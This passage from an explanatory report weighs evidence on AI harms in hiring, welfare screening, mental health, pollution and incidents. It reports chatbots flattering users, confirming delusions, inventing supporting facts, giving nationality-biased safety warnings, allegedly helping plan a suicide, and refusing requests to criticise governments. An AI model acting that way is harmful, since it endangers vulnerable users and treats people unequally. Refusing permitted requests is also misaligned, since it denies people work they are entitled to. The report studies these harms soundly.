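All 939 people would have got at least one recommendation. The least successful person would have been recommended by 52 models, about 11% of the total. So everyone in the sample met at least one of the vendor's own standards, although this doesn't show that they would have done any of the jobs well. The least successful person could also have needed many applications to get a recommendation. If they had picked positions at random, they would have had about a one in three chance of failing at all of the first ten, and about a 6% chance of failing at all of the first 25.

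Because people don't apply to positions at random or to all of them, the researchers ran a more realistic simulation. They limited each applicant to models that had assessed someone with whom the applicant had at least one model in common in the real data. The average applicant had 145 such models. Applicants needed to submit 25 applications to bring systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. The average person in the records had submitted 1.24 applications.

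The researchers don't know whom the employers hired after receiving the recommendations. Some employers saw a score in three colours or five bands instead of a yes-or-no recommendation, and might have treated a borderline applicant differently from a clear failure. These game-based models also predate the use of chatbots to read CVs. In tests and simulations by Kim and colleagues, large AI models agree with each other more than chance predicts, but nobody has published similar records for a vendor that uses such models to screen applicants.

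### Field studies in which AI helped applicants

The pymetrics records include no applicants whom people screened for the same jobs without the algorithms, so they can't show whether applicants would have done better under human screening. A randomised field experiment can compare the two.

For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel ran an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large companies. They randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The main results compare the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human or to the AI, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, and a human recruiter reviewed every interview and decided whether to make an offer.

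Applicants whom the AI interviewed got offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for the others. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be employed there a month later. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. The transcripts suggest that the offer rate was higher because the AI covered more topics and drew out more of the information that recruiters use.

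Switching to the AI also nearly halved the share of surveyed applicants who reported gender discrimination, from 5.98% to 3.30%. This is encouraging, but the survey measured how applicants felt the interviewer treated them, not whether women and men got offers at equal rates.

The gain in offers might shrink if every applicant had an AI interview. Recruiters made an offer to anyone they judged good enough, but an employer with a fixed number of vacancies would have to raise its standard if all its applicants came across better. The AI also didn't suit everyone, since 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that the technology is probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants. (He took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment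 firm after the study ended.)

For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 3,000 applicants for real technology jobs in the United States and had both professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool score 1,019 interviews. The AI gave women and underrepresented minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants, higher scores than the recruiters did. Shortlists based on its scores included over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more minority candidates. Its scores also predicted applicants' employment a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did, so the more diverse shortlists don't seem to have been less accurate.

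Many applicants never reached the scoring stage. Requiring some applicants to record answers on their own, without an interviewer, cut the share who continued with their application by 45 percentage points compared with having no interview. A live online interview cut it by 17 points. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. An auditor who calculates impact ratios from the AI's scores would miss the applicants who dropped out, because they have no score.

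Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, found a similar drawback. AI interviews gave recruiters better shortlists, but 75% of the applicants invited to one did not complete it. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and an employer can require one of 30,000 people at little cost to itself.

### Recruiters who correct an AI

In the laboratory experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people adopted nearly all of a hiring tool's moderate bias. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, did not. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined 58,765 searches for candidates there between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI recommended 100 CVs from the portal's database, and the recruiter could look through them or skip them before searching by hand. Kaya and Bogers then divided the rate at which women were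 selected by the rate for men:

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiter who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiter who looked at the AI's list first | 0.85 |

The first row is hypothetical, because a recruiter always decided whom to contact. When recruiters chose from the AI's list, the ratio among the people they contacted was 0.79, so they corrected part of the list's skew. They had more opportunity to do so than Wilson's participants, who chose among equally good candidates and had four minutes. The search results hid names, photos and gender, so the recruiters probably weren't just looking for women. They may have been rejecting poor matches, more of whom happened to be men.

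Recruiters chose when to look at the AI's list, often based on how difficult a vacancy seemed, so the last two rows may reflect different kinds of vacancy. The ratio also compares everyone in the database, whether or not they suited the jobs on offer. A month with many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if nobody was biased. The mix of jobs can't be the whole explanation, though, because recruiters contacted men at a higher rate in 74 of 87 occupational categories.

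An algorithm's design also affects which applicants it overlooks. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) compared standard screening algorithms, which favour applicants from groups with a proven record, with one that also credits the potential of applicants from groups about which there is little evidence. The study used nearly 90,000 applications to a single Fortune 500 company, according to MIT Sloan. The algorithm that credited potential selected candidates who were more diverse and more likely to be hired than those the company had chosen. The standard algorithms improved hiring rates but not diversity.

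This result supports the theoretical worry that a system's mistakes stay hidden if it never selects unfamiliar candidates. But the company had rejected about 95% of applicants based on their CVs, so the researchers could only estimate how most of the algorithm's new choices would have turned out.

### Amsterdam's attempt to remove bias

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for investigation. An investigator could ask for an applicant's bank statements or visit her home, so being wrongly flagged harmed her even if she later got the money. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, follows the model from its first test to a live pilot.

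Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, on matters such as housing, income and past benefits, but not nationality or sex. The city trained it on past investigations. In a test of the first version, the results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality were:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
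| Flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on every measure except the second, where a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The first three measures are linked:

share wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that were wrong

For non-Dutch applicants this is 0.530 × 0.333, or 17.7%. The table also implies that staff judged about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones to be worth investigating. When these rates differ between groups, an imperfect model generally can't equalise all four measures at once. The city chose to equalise the share of applicants wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

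To do this, the city gave more weight in training to past applicants with Western nationalities whose applications had needed investigation, and to those with non-Western nationalities whose applications had not. Before the change, the non-Western group was almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. Afterwards the two groups were nearly equal, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown on one measure.

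The city then used the model on all new applications for about three months in 2023, and the bias reversed. Dutch nationals were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model was meant to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. In November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project.

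Lighthouse Reports could explain why the model flagged too many people, but not the reversal. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the model predicted far too many problems. A higher threshold for flagging would have fixed that. The reversal may have come from a change in who applied, or from chance if the numbers in the pilot were small.

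The caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, but they had not shown the bias against non-Dutch applicants that the first model did. Nobody can say whether the final model was fairer than the caseworkers, because it replaced their screening during the pilot, leaving no comparison group.

The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the public Algorithm Register still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive traits, a claim based on tests before the pilot. The entry lists Smart Check as out of use but does not mention the reversal in the pilot, so it would give readers the wrong impression of how well the debiasing worked.

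### Outcomes without an explanation

Barcelona's public employment agency has years of records on hiring outcomes but can't explain those outcomes. Its staff search for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, and send shortlists to employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The agency shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men for full-time jobs, a women-to-men ratio of 0.76. For part-time jobs the ratio was 1.03. The full-time gap isn't visible in the overall figures, in which women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired.

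The gap between women's and men's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, without any documented change to the software. An audit of only one of those years would have been a poor guide to the gap in the other.

Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the platform, the staff or the mix of candidates caused the disparities. The vendor kept its ranking method secret, even from the agency. The agency did not record which search terms its staff used or which candidates the search left out, and the data contained nothing about skills or experience.

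### Why such records are rare

Vendors and employers have little reason to release their records, because evidence of adverse impact can prompt an investigation or support a lawsuit against them. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their study will make other vendors less willing to share data. Under their agreement with pymetrics, the company could review the paper for 30 days and remove confidential information, but it could not block publication. The agreement also barred the researchers from sharing the data, and their access ended in December 2025, so other researchers can't check the results without a new agreement.

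Attempts to prevent discrimination can also remove the data needed to detect it. In 2021 Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender so that recruiters could not take it into account. Kaya and Bogers then had to infer gender from first names. This worked well for Danish users, but names are much less reliable for inferring race and don't indicate disability. In Barcelona, 24% of records lacked the candidate's gender.

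Privacy law also restricts access to these records, though Amsterdam found a way to allow outside testing. After a public records request, the city released its code and several versions of the model, access that the Pulitzer Center calls unprecedented. It could not legally release individual applications, so it ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and gave them only the totals for each group. Outsiders had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Even so, other agencies and vendors could copy the arrangement.

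Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators consider requiring hiring vendors to give researchers access to their data, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for the largest online platforms. Regulators could also use their existing investigative powers to get vendors' records, which already link the same applicant's results at many employers. They could then check for systemic rejection, which no single employer can see and mandatory bias audits don't measure.

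Researchers with access to several vendors' records could test whether products built on the same large AI model reject the same people. They could also run a new model on past applications before an employer adopts it. To find out whether rejected applicants would have been good at the job, they would also need employers' records, and some employers would have to hire a few people the model had turned down.

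## Usage logs, clinical records and surveys on health

Trials with a thousand participants will usually miss outcomes as rare as a suicide attempt. A developer can look for warning signs in the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, and in October 2025 OpenAI published its estimates for ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated the share of people active in a given week who show signs of three kinds of distress. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives these numbers:

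| Sign | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one kind of sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. By September 2026 OpenAI claimed over 1 billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. At the same rates, 1 billion users would include 700,000 people in the first row and 1.5 million in each of the others. But the rates may have changed, and OpenAI warned that its later measurements might not be comparable with these.

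### What the counts measure

OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of how distress appears in conversations, had outside clinicians review them, and used a system to flag conversations with those signs. The flags are not diagnoses, and some will be wrong, perhaps because a user is drafting a novel or asking about a relative.

False alarms can make up much of what a system flags when the thing it looks for is rare, as with AI moderation of posts. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 80% of them but also flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag 0.07% of users, and about four in ten flags would be wrong. If only 0.01% of users showed such signs, and the system still caught 80% of them but flagged 0.062% of everyone else, it would again flag 0.07% of users, but nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to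 tolerate some false positives, but it gives no error rates.

A weekly share also isn't enough to work out how many people are affected in a year. The yearly share would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs of psychosis every week, and 3.6% if they were different people each week.

In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. ChatGPT's weekly 0.15% would match that rate if each of those people wrote explicitly about suicide to ChatGPT in five or six weeks of the year. Many would never mention it to a chatbot, while others are suicidal for months, so 0.15% could be higher or lower than we should expect. The survey also covered only US adults, while ChatGPT's users live all over the world and include teenagers.

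The comparison for psychosis is equally rough. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 in 300 people have schizophrenia, nearly five times OpenAI's 0.07%, but most people with schizophrenia are not in an acute episode in any given week. There is no earlier base rate for emotional attachment to a chatbot.

### Whether AI causes the distress

At least three explanations fit these counts. ChatGPT may cause some of the distress, distressed people may turn to ChatGPT more than others, or users may be no more distressed than anyone else but leave a written record of their distress.

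Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that chatbots could contribute to delusions when an already vulnerable user talks to one intensively and it agrees too readily or invents supporting facts. However, *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that people with psychosis have built the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century. A patient who once believed that satellites were sending her messages might now believe it of a chatbot.

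Timing alone does not show whether chatbot use caused a crisis. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, compulsive use, poor sleep and withdrawal from other people may come before a crisis. But poor sleep and withdrawal are also common early signs of psychosis. Someone might start talking to a chatbot at night because she is becoming ill, and its agreement might then make her worse.

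Researchers could ask chatbot users and non-users the same survey questions about mental health. If AI only made existing distress visible, the two groups should be about equally distressed. A higher rate of distress among users would not show whether it began before they used the chatbot. To find that out, researchers would need groups that differ only in which chatbot they can use.

Developers could create such groups by giving a new model to a random subset of their users a few months before its general release. Researchers could then compare psychiatric admissions in the two groups, with the users' consent and strict privacy protection. A difference in admissions would suggest that the new model was the cause. Because the test would compare two models, it could not measure the effect of using a chatbot rather than none, but it could include the hundreds of thousands of people needed to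 study rare outcomes.

### Emotional support and personal decisions

Anthropic has published several analyses of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, using an automated tool that classifies and summarises them so that staff don't have to read them. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started with about 4.5 million conversations and looked for those in which people turned to Claude for emotional or psychological needs, such as coaching, counselling or company. These made up 2.9%. Companionship and roleplay together accounted for less than 0.5%.

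Users' messages became slightly more positive during these conversations, which Anthropic finds reassuring. However, people often begin by describing a problem, so their first messages would tend to be the most negative anyway. The average could also improve even if a few conversations went very badly. The analysis did not cover delusions or extreme use, and it could not detect dependence because it counted conversations without following individual users.

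A later analysis, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), found that users asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of some 639,000 conversations, each from a different user. Health and wellness was the largest topic, at 27% of those conversations, or roughly 10,000. Some users said they had asked Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. Without Claude, they may have had no advice at all, and the transcripts can't show whether that would have been better for them.

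Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a paper from Anthropic and two other institutions, examined whether users hand over their judgment to Claude. They took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and another rated the rest from none to severe on three risks:

- Claude could distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion
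- the user leaves moral judgments to Claude
- the user leaves personal decisions or actions to Claude, for example by sending messages to a partner exactly as Claude wrote them

Potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three severe risks, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Milder forms were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude*. Users showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations.

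Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a risk had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had acted on Claude's advice or used its wording in ways that went against their own values, and some regretted it immediately.

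The researchers consider these figures a likely lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot. That would be right if the classifier made few false alarms, but its reported accuracy doesn't show that false alarms were rare for severe cases. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this measure counts a moderate case rated as severe as a match.

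Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risk more often than to the average conversation. Most participants in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues also preferred the sycophantic chatbot. Among conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate or severe risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but one possibility is that different people were sending feedback.

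### Psychiatric records

Clinical records can show whether a chatbot user became ill, which a developer's logs can't. An early study, described in Aarhus University's *New research*, covered 53,974 patients who had contact with one Danish region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched more than 10 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings. They found these terms in 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers then read each of these notes to judge whether it was compatible with harm from a chatbot.

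They found 38 such patients, or 0.07% of the total. Eleven had delusions, six had been suicidal or harmed themselves, and five had an eating disorder. In the same notes, 32 patients had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, for instance to learn about their illness or feel less lonely.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, ran a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, they found 73 with a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI. In 28 of them (0.013% of all patients), a chatbot seemed to have made the psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI in unrelated ways, such as looking up recipes.

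The shares of 0.07% and 0.013% are not rates of harm. Clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the studies counted a patient only if the subject came up and somebody recorded it. Both studies also divided by all patients, including those who had never used a chatbot. These problems lower the shares, but the shares also include some patients who would have become just as ill without a chatbot, which raises them.

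Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the Danish researchers, calls their cases the tip of the iceberg, according to Neuroscience News. Many similar cases probably did go unrecorded, but we don't know how many of the recorded ones a chatbot caused. Østergaard also thinks the number of such notes rose partly because staff had become more aware of the technology.

The 0.013% reported by Bergson and colleagues covers more than three years and counts patients whose psychosis seemed worse because of a chatbot. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's, but the resemblance means little because the figures measure different things.

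Comparing patients within the Vanderbilt study is more informative. Of the 28 patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 who used AI in ways unrelated to their psychosis. People early in the illness may be particularly vulnerable, but clinicians may also look harder for a trigger in a first episode and so ask more about chatbots.

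Chatbots rarely seemed to have started the illness. The researchers judged that a chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Most of the 28 people had received psychiatric treatment before, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication.

Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for flattering its users. However, more than half of the study period fell after that date, and chatbots were also gaining users. Bergson and colleagues say their study design can't establish that the model was responsible.

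Summaries of such research sometimes omit this caution. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that chatbot use "directly led" to worse mental health and even suicides. The entry describes a study by Danish researchers, who wrote that the notes they studied were not evidence of a causal effect.

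### Case reports

Case reports give details that large record studies lack, but many patients had other possible triggers. *You're Not Crazy* describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who became ill after 36 hours without sleep, while taking a prescribed stimulant. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin attribute his mania to drugs, so the chatbot may have made it harder to treat without causing it.

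*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, starting three months before she came to hospital. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived with delusions of grandeur, but also with a fever and a week of total insomnia, and doctors tested her extensively for a physical illness.

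The methods used to find cases also favour dramatic ones. Hamilton Morrin and colleagues collected 17 cases from news articles published between April and June 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences when the *New York Times* asked, and that most of these experiences were negative. Clinicians with a troubling case to describe had more reason to reply than others.

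UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. The comparison could help establish the order of events, such as whether a delusion appeared in a patient's messages before the chatbot endorsed it. To estimate how often chatbots do harm, the team would also need logs from similar people who did not become ill.

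### How many people ask chatbots about health

Surveys can estimate how many people use chatbots, which hospital records don't show. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and weighted the results to represent teenagers living with their parents, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. About two thirds used chatbots, and 59% used ChatGPT, as Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots* reports. Only 3% used Claude, and Anthropic requires its users to be adults, so its logs provide very little information about teenagers.

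Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites data from the research organisation RAND in which 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21, and 22% of those aged 18 to 21, sought mental health advice from generative AI. Psychosis most often begins at about that age, so chatbot use and a first episode will often coincide by chance. Aquilina cites another survey, in which 25% of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for mental health support.

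The use of AI for companionship is harder to measure because surveys define it differently. In a 2025 survey of about 1,000 American teenagers by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, 72% had tried an AI companion at least once, and a third had used one for social interaction or relationships.

The health research organisation KFF found in 2024 that about one in six American adults used chatbots at least monthly for health information. That figure is probably too low now. Estimates of mental health use among people who already use these models range from 24% to 48.7%, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. The Danish and Vanderbilt studies would need estimates for psychiatric patients, but there are few, as *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes.

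These shares are compatible with the much lower 2.9% of Claude conversations that Anthropic classed as emotional, because they are shares of people rather than of conversations. If every user had 100 conversations a year, including three about personal troubles, a survey would find that 100% of users sought support, while only 3% of the conversations in the logs would be about personal troubles.

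### Whether changes to chatbots helped

Alongside its estimates of distress, OpenAI reported the results of an update to GPT-5, which was then ChatGPT's default model. It had trained the model to recognise distress, avoid endorsing delusions and direct people to professional help. In real conversations, replies that fell short of its guidelines became about 65% less common for psychosis and mania and for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less common for emotional reliance. OpenAI did not state how common these replies had been before, so we can't convert the reductions into a number of people.

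OpenAI also tested the model on difficult conversations. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. But according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model would probably do better on such cases even without special training, because some of the earlier failures happened by chance.

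Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found smaller improvements, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies. They agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of the replies, so what counts as a good reply is somewhat uncertain. Still, the new model's replies seem better in real conversations, automated tests and clinicians' ratings.

Anthropic reports a similar improvement. Claude gave excessively agreeable answers in 25% of conversations about relationships, so the company trained a newer model, Opus 4.7, on invented examples of such conversations. In tests, Opus 4.7 gave such answers half as often as the previous model. The tests included conversations in which earlier versions had failed, and Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the change.

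The Youth AI Safety Institute, which is part of Common Sense Media and receives some of its funding from AI companies, tested ChatGPT before and after OpenAI introduced a mode for teenagers in August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised stronger protections and more controls for parents. Using more than 4,000 prompts, the institute found that the new mode reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay but failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it.

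The institute's testers also used more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and no parent received an alert. Only accounts with weeks of such conversations triggered an alert. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how often and how quickly alerts reach parents.

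On the day the institute published its results, OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. Teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on it on average, and fewer than 2% used it for over three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Nearly half of those who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes. OpenAI presents this as a sign that the reminders work, but many of these teenagers would have stopped anyway. The company could measure the reminders' effect by withholding them from a random group.

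None of these tests measured whether users' health improved. A better reply to a suicidal user is worth having, but it may come too late, or the user may ignore it.

### Illness from data-centre pollution

The power plants and backup generators that supply data centres release fine particles, and also gases that turn into more particles in the air. Researchers estimate the cost of the resulting illness by multiplying along this chain:

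health cost = electricity used × pollution per unit of electricity × exposure per unit of pollution × illness per unit of exposure × cost per case

In 2024 Shaolei Ren and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, and Caltech used a US government model of how pollution spreads to estimate the health cost of air pollution from American data centres. They projected that by 2030 it could exceed $20 billion a year, with about 1,300 premature deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms. The estimate covers all data centres, including those that do no AI work.

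Nobody could check the figure by counting deaths, because 1,300 would be roughly 0.04% of the about three million American deaths each year, and death certificates would not list data centres as a cause. Decades of research strongly support a link between fine particles and early death, so causation is less doubtful here than for chatbots and psychosis, although the size of the effect is much less certain.

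Because the estimate multiplies several terms together, moderate errors in each can produce a large error in the result. If three of the five terms were each too high by half, the final estimate would be more than three times too high. The most disputable assumptions are how fast demand will grow and which power plants will meet it. A new data centre may keep an old coal plant open, or its owner may pay for wind and solar power that nobody would otherwise have built. The estimate also depends on how many hours backup generators are assumed to run, because their permits allow far more pollution than they normally emit.

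The total also depends heavily on the value placed on a life. US agencies have used values of more than $10 million per death, so the 1,300 deaths account for most of the $20 billion. A national total doesn't show how unevenly the burden is distributed. Ren and colleagues estimated that the burden per household could be 200 times higher in the worst-affected communities than in the least affected.

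## Incident reports and lawsuits

Many harms first become known through one person's complaint, such as a screenshot a user posts or a chat log a parent finds after a death. Journalists can check whether the complaint is genuine and whether other people get the same result. Incident databases collect such reports, and courts can make a company hand over records that outsiders would otherwise never see. All of this evidence starts from a harm that somebody noticed, so it is much more useful for showing that a harm can happen than for estimating how often it does.

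### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions from anyone, and most of them are news articles. Editors review each submission and group reports of the same event under one numbered incident. An incident is an alleged harm or near-harm in which an AI system played some part, so an entry doesn't mean anyone has established the cause.

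The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates most of this work. Its monitor scans the news, groups articles about the same event and uses AI to label each event. An event is an *incident* if harm has occurred and a *hazard* if harm is only plausible. Other labels record the industry, the people affected and the type of harm.

One entry shows how loosely these labels can fit. OECD's *AI Chatbots Amplify Government Censorship, Restricting Global Free Expression* logs the Oversight Board's test of ten models, which refused to criticise restrictive governments more often than permissive ones. The AI-generated explanation calls the harm "realized and ongoing" and classifies the event as an incident. But the Board's researchers sent all the requests themselves, so the test did not stop any member of the public from writing a flyer. The same models probably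 do refuse real users, perhaps a great many of them, but nobody counted those refusals. The entry adds one to the monitor's total, as a single death would. (A notice on the page warns that it does not represent the OECD's official views.)

Such totals are not rates. The number of entries depends on at least three things:

entries ≈ uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that become an entry

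If models caused half as much harm per use, but people used them three times as much and journalists reported twice as large a share of the harms, the number of entries in an incident database would triple (0.5 × 3 × 2). A developer can still learn a lot from such a database, for instance that another company's product has already failed in a way its own might.

### From a viral video to a test

In August 2026 people began typing "I'm alone with a…" and a nationality into Google and comparing the AI summaries above the search results. On 23 August the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two such searches. The summary for an Italian recommended enjoying the Italian charm while listening to one's intuition, but the summary for an Algerian quickly gave the number for the police in case the user felt in danger.

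The video amounts to a counterfactual audit with one pair of prompts. Viewers couldn't tell whether the comedian had tried many nationalities and picked the worst contrast. The French technology site Next therefore repeated the test on Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude (Saliou, 2026, *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*). All three tended to favour the Western nationalities over several African ones, to varying degrees, and portrayed Roma people as dangerous. Only Gemini reacted to the bare statement, but ChatGPT and Claude gave comparable answers once Next had turned it into a question (Hajdari, 2026, *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*).

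This shifted the complaint away from a single product, because similar answers from three developers' chatbots suggest a common source, such as stereotypes in the web text they were all trained on. A strange answer from one search engine might come from a fault in that product.

Capoccia (2026), in *L’IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali*, reports a wider test in Italian, in which the fact-checking site Facta tried about 45 nationalities in Google's search. Five of them (Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian and Albanian) drew the same emergency warning. Indian and Chinese did not, although an English-speaking user had received warnings about both. "Christian" and "white person" also drew a warning, while "Muslim" and "Black person" did not. The bias by nationality seems real, since five nationalities are unlikely to draw an identical warning by chance, but it does not extend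 to every minority and varies with the language and wording.

Google had already conceded on 20 August, three days before the video, that the results for such searches were "not what they should be". By 26 August the viral prompts were producing generic answers, according to a HuffPost report that Hajdari cites. Facta's tests on 26 and 27 August still produced warnings in Italian, so the repair may have reached some languages before others. A quick repair is good for users, but nobody can test the original system anymore. The newsrooms could not say how many people had seen such an answer before the story spread, and probably few people type that phrase unprompted.

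### Suits over suicides, delusions and medical advice

A lawsuit starts with a complaint, which is one side's account. Evidence may emerge later, when the parties exchange documents and a judge decides what the public may see. A judgment on the merits comes last, unless the parties settle. Most suits over chatbots and health are still at the complaint or evidence stage.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT helped him plan his death. OpenAI responded in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both claims could be true, because a long record of conversations can contain both good and terrible replies.

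Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT drove people to suicide or harmful delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems. In February 2026 a court ordered the coordination of many of the Californian cases, a procedural step that does not decide who is right. According to the *Case Update* from the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs, one court in San Francisco will handle the cases together because they concern GPT-4o and share questions of law and fact.

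Another group of suits concerns medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that a woman's parents allege the chatbot designed a schedule for her to stop taking the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a man's allegation that inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. The trial by Bean and colleagues used written scenarios, so its participants could not come to harm. These suits describe how real patients might be harmed, though the plaintiffs still have to prove that the advice changed what the patients did.

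#### The states' cases

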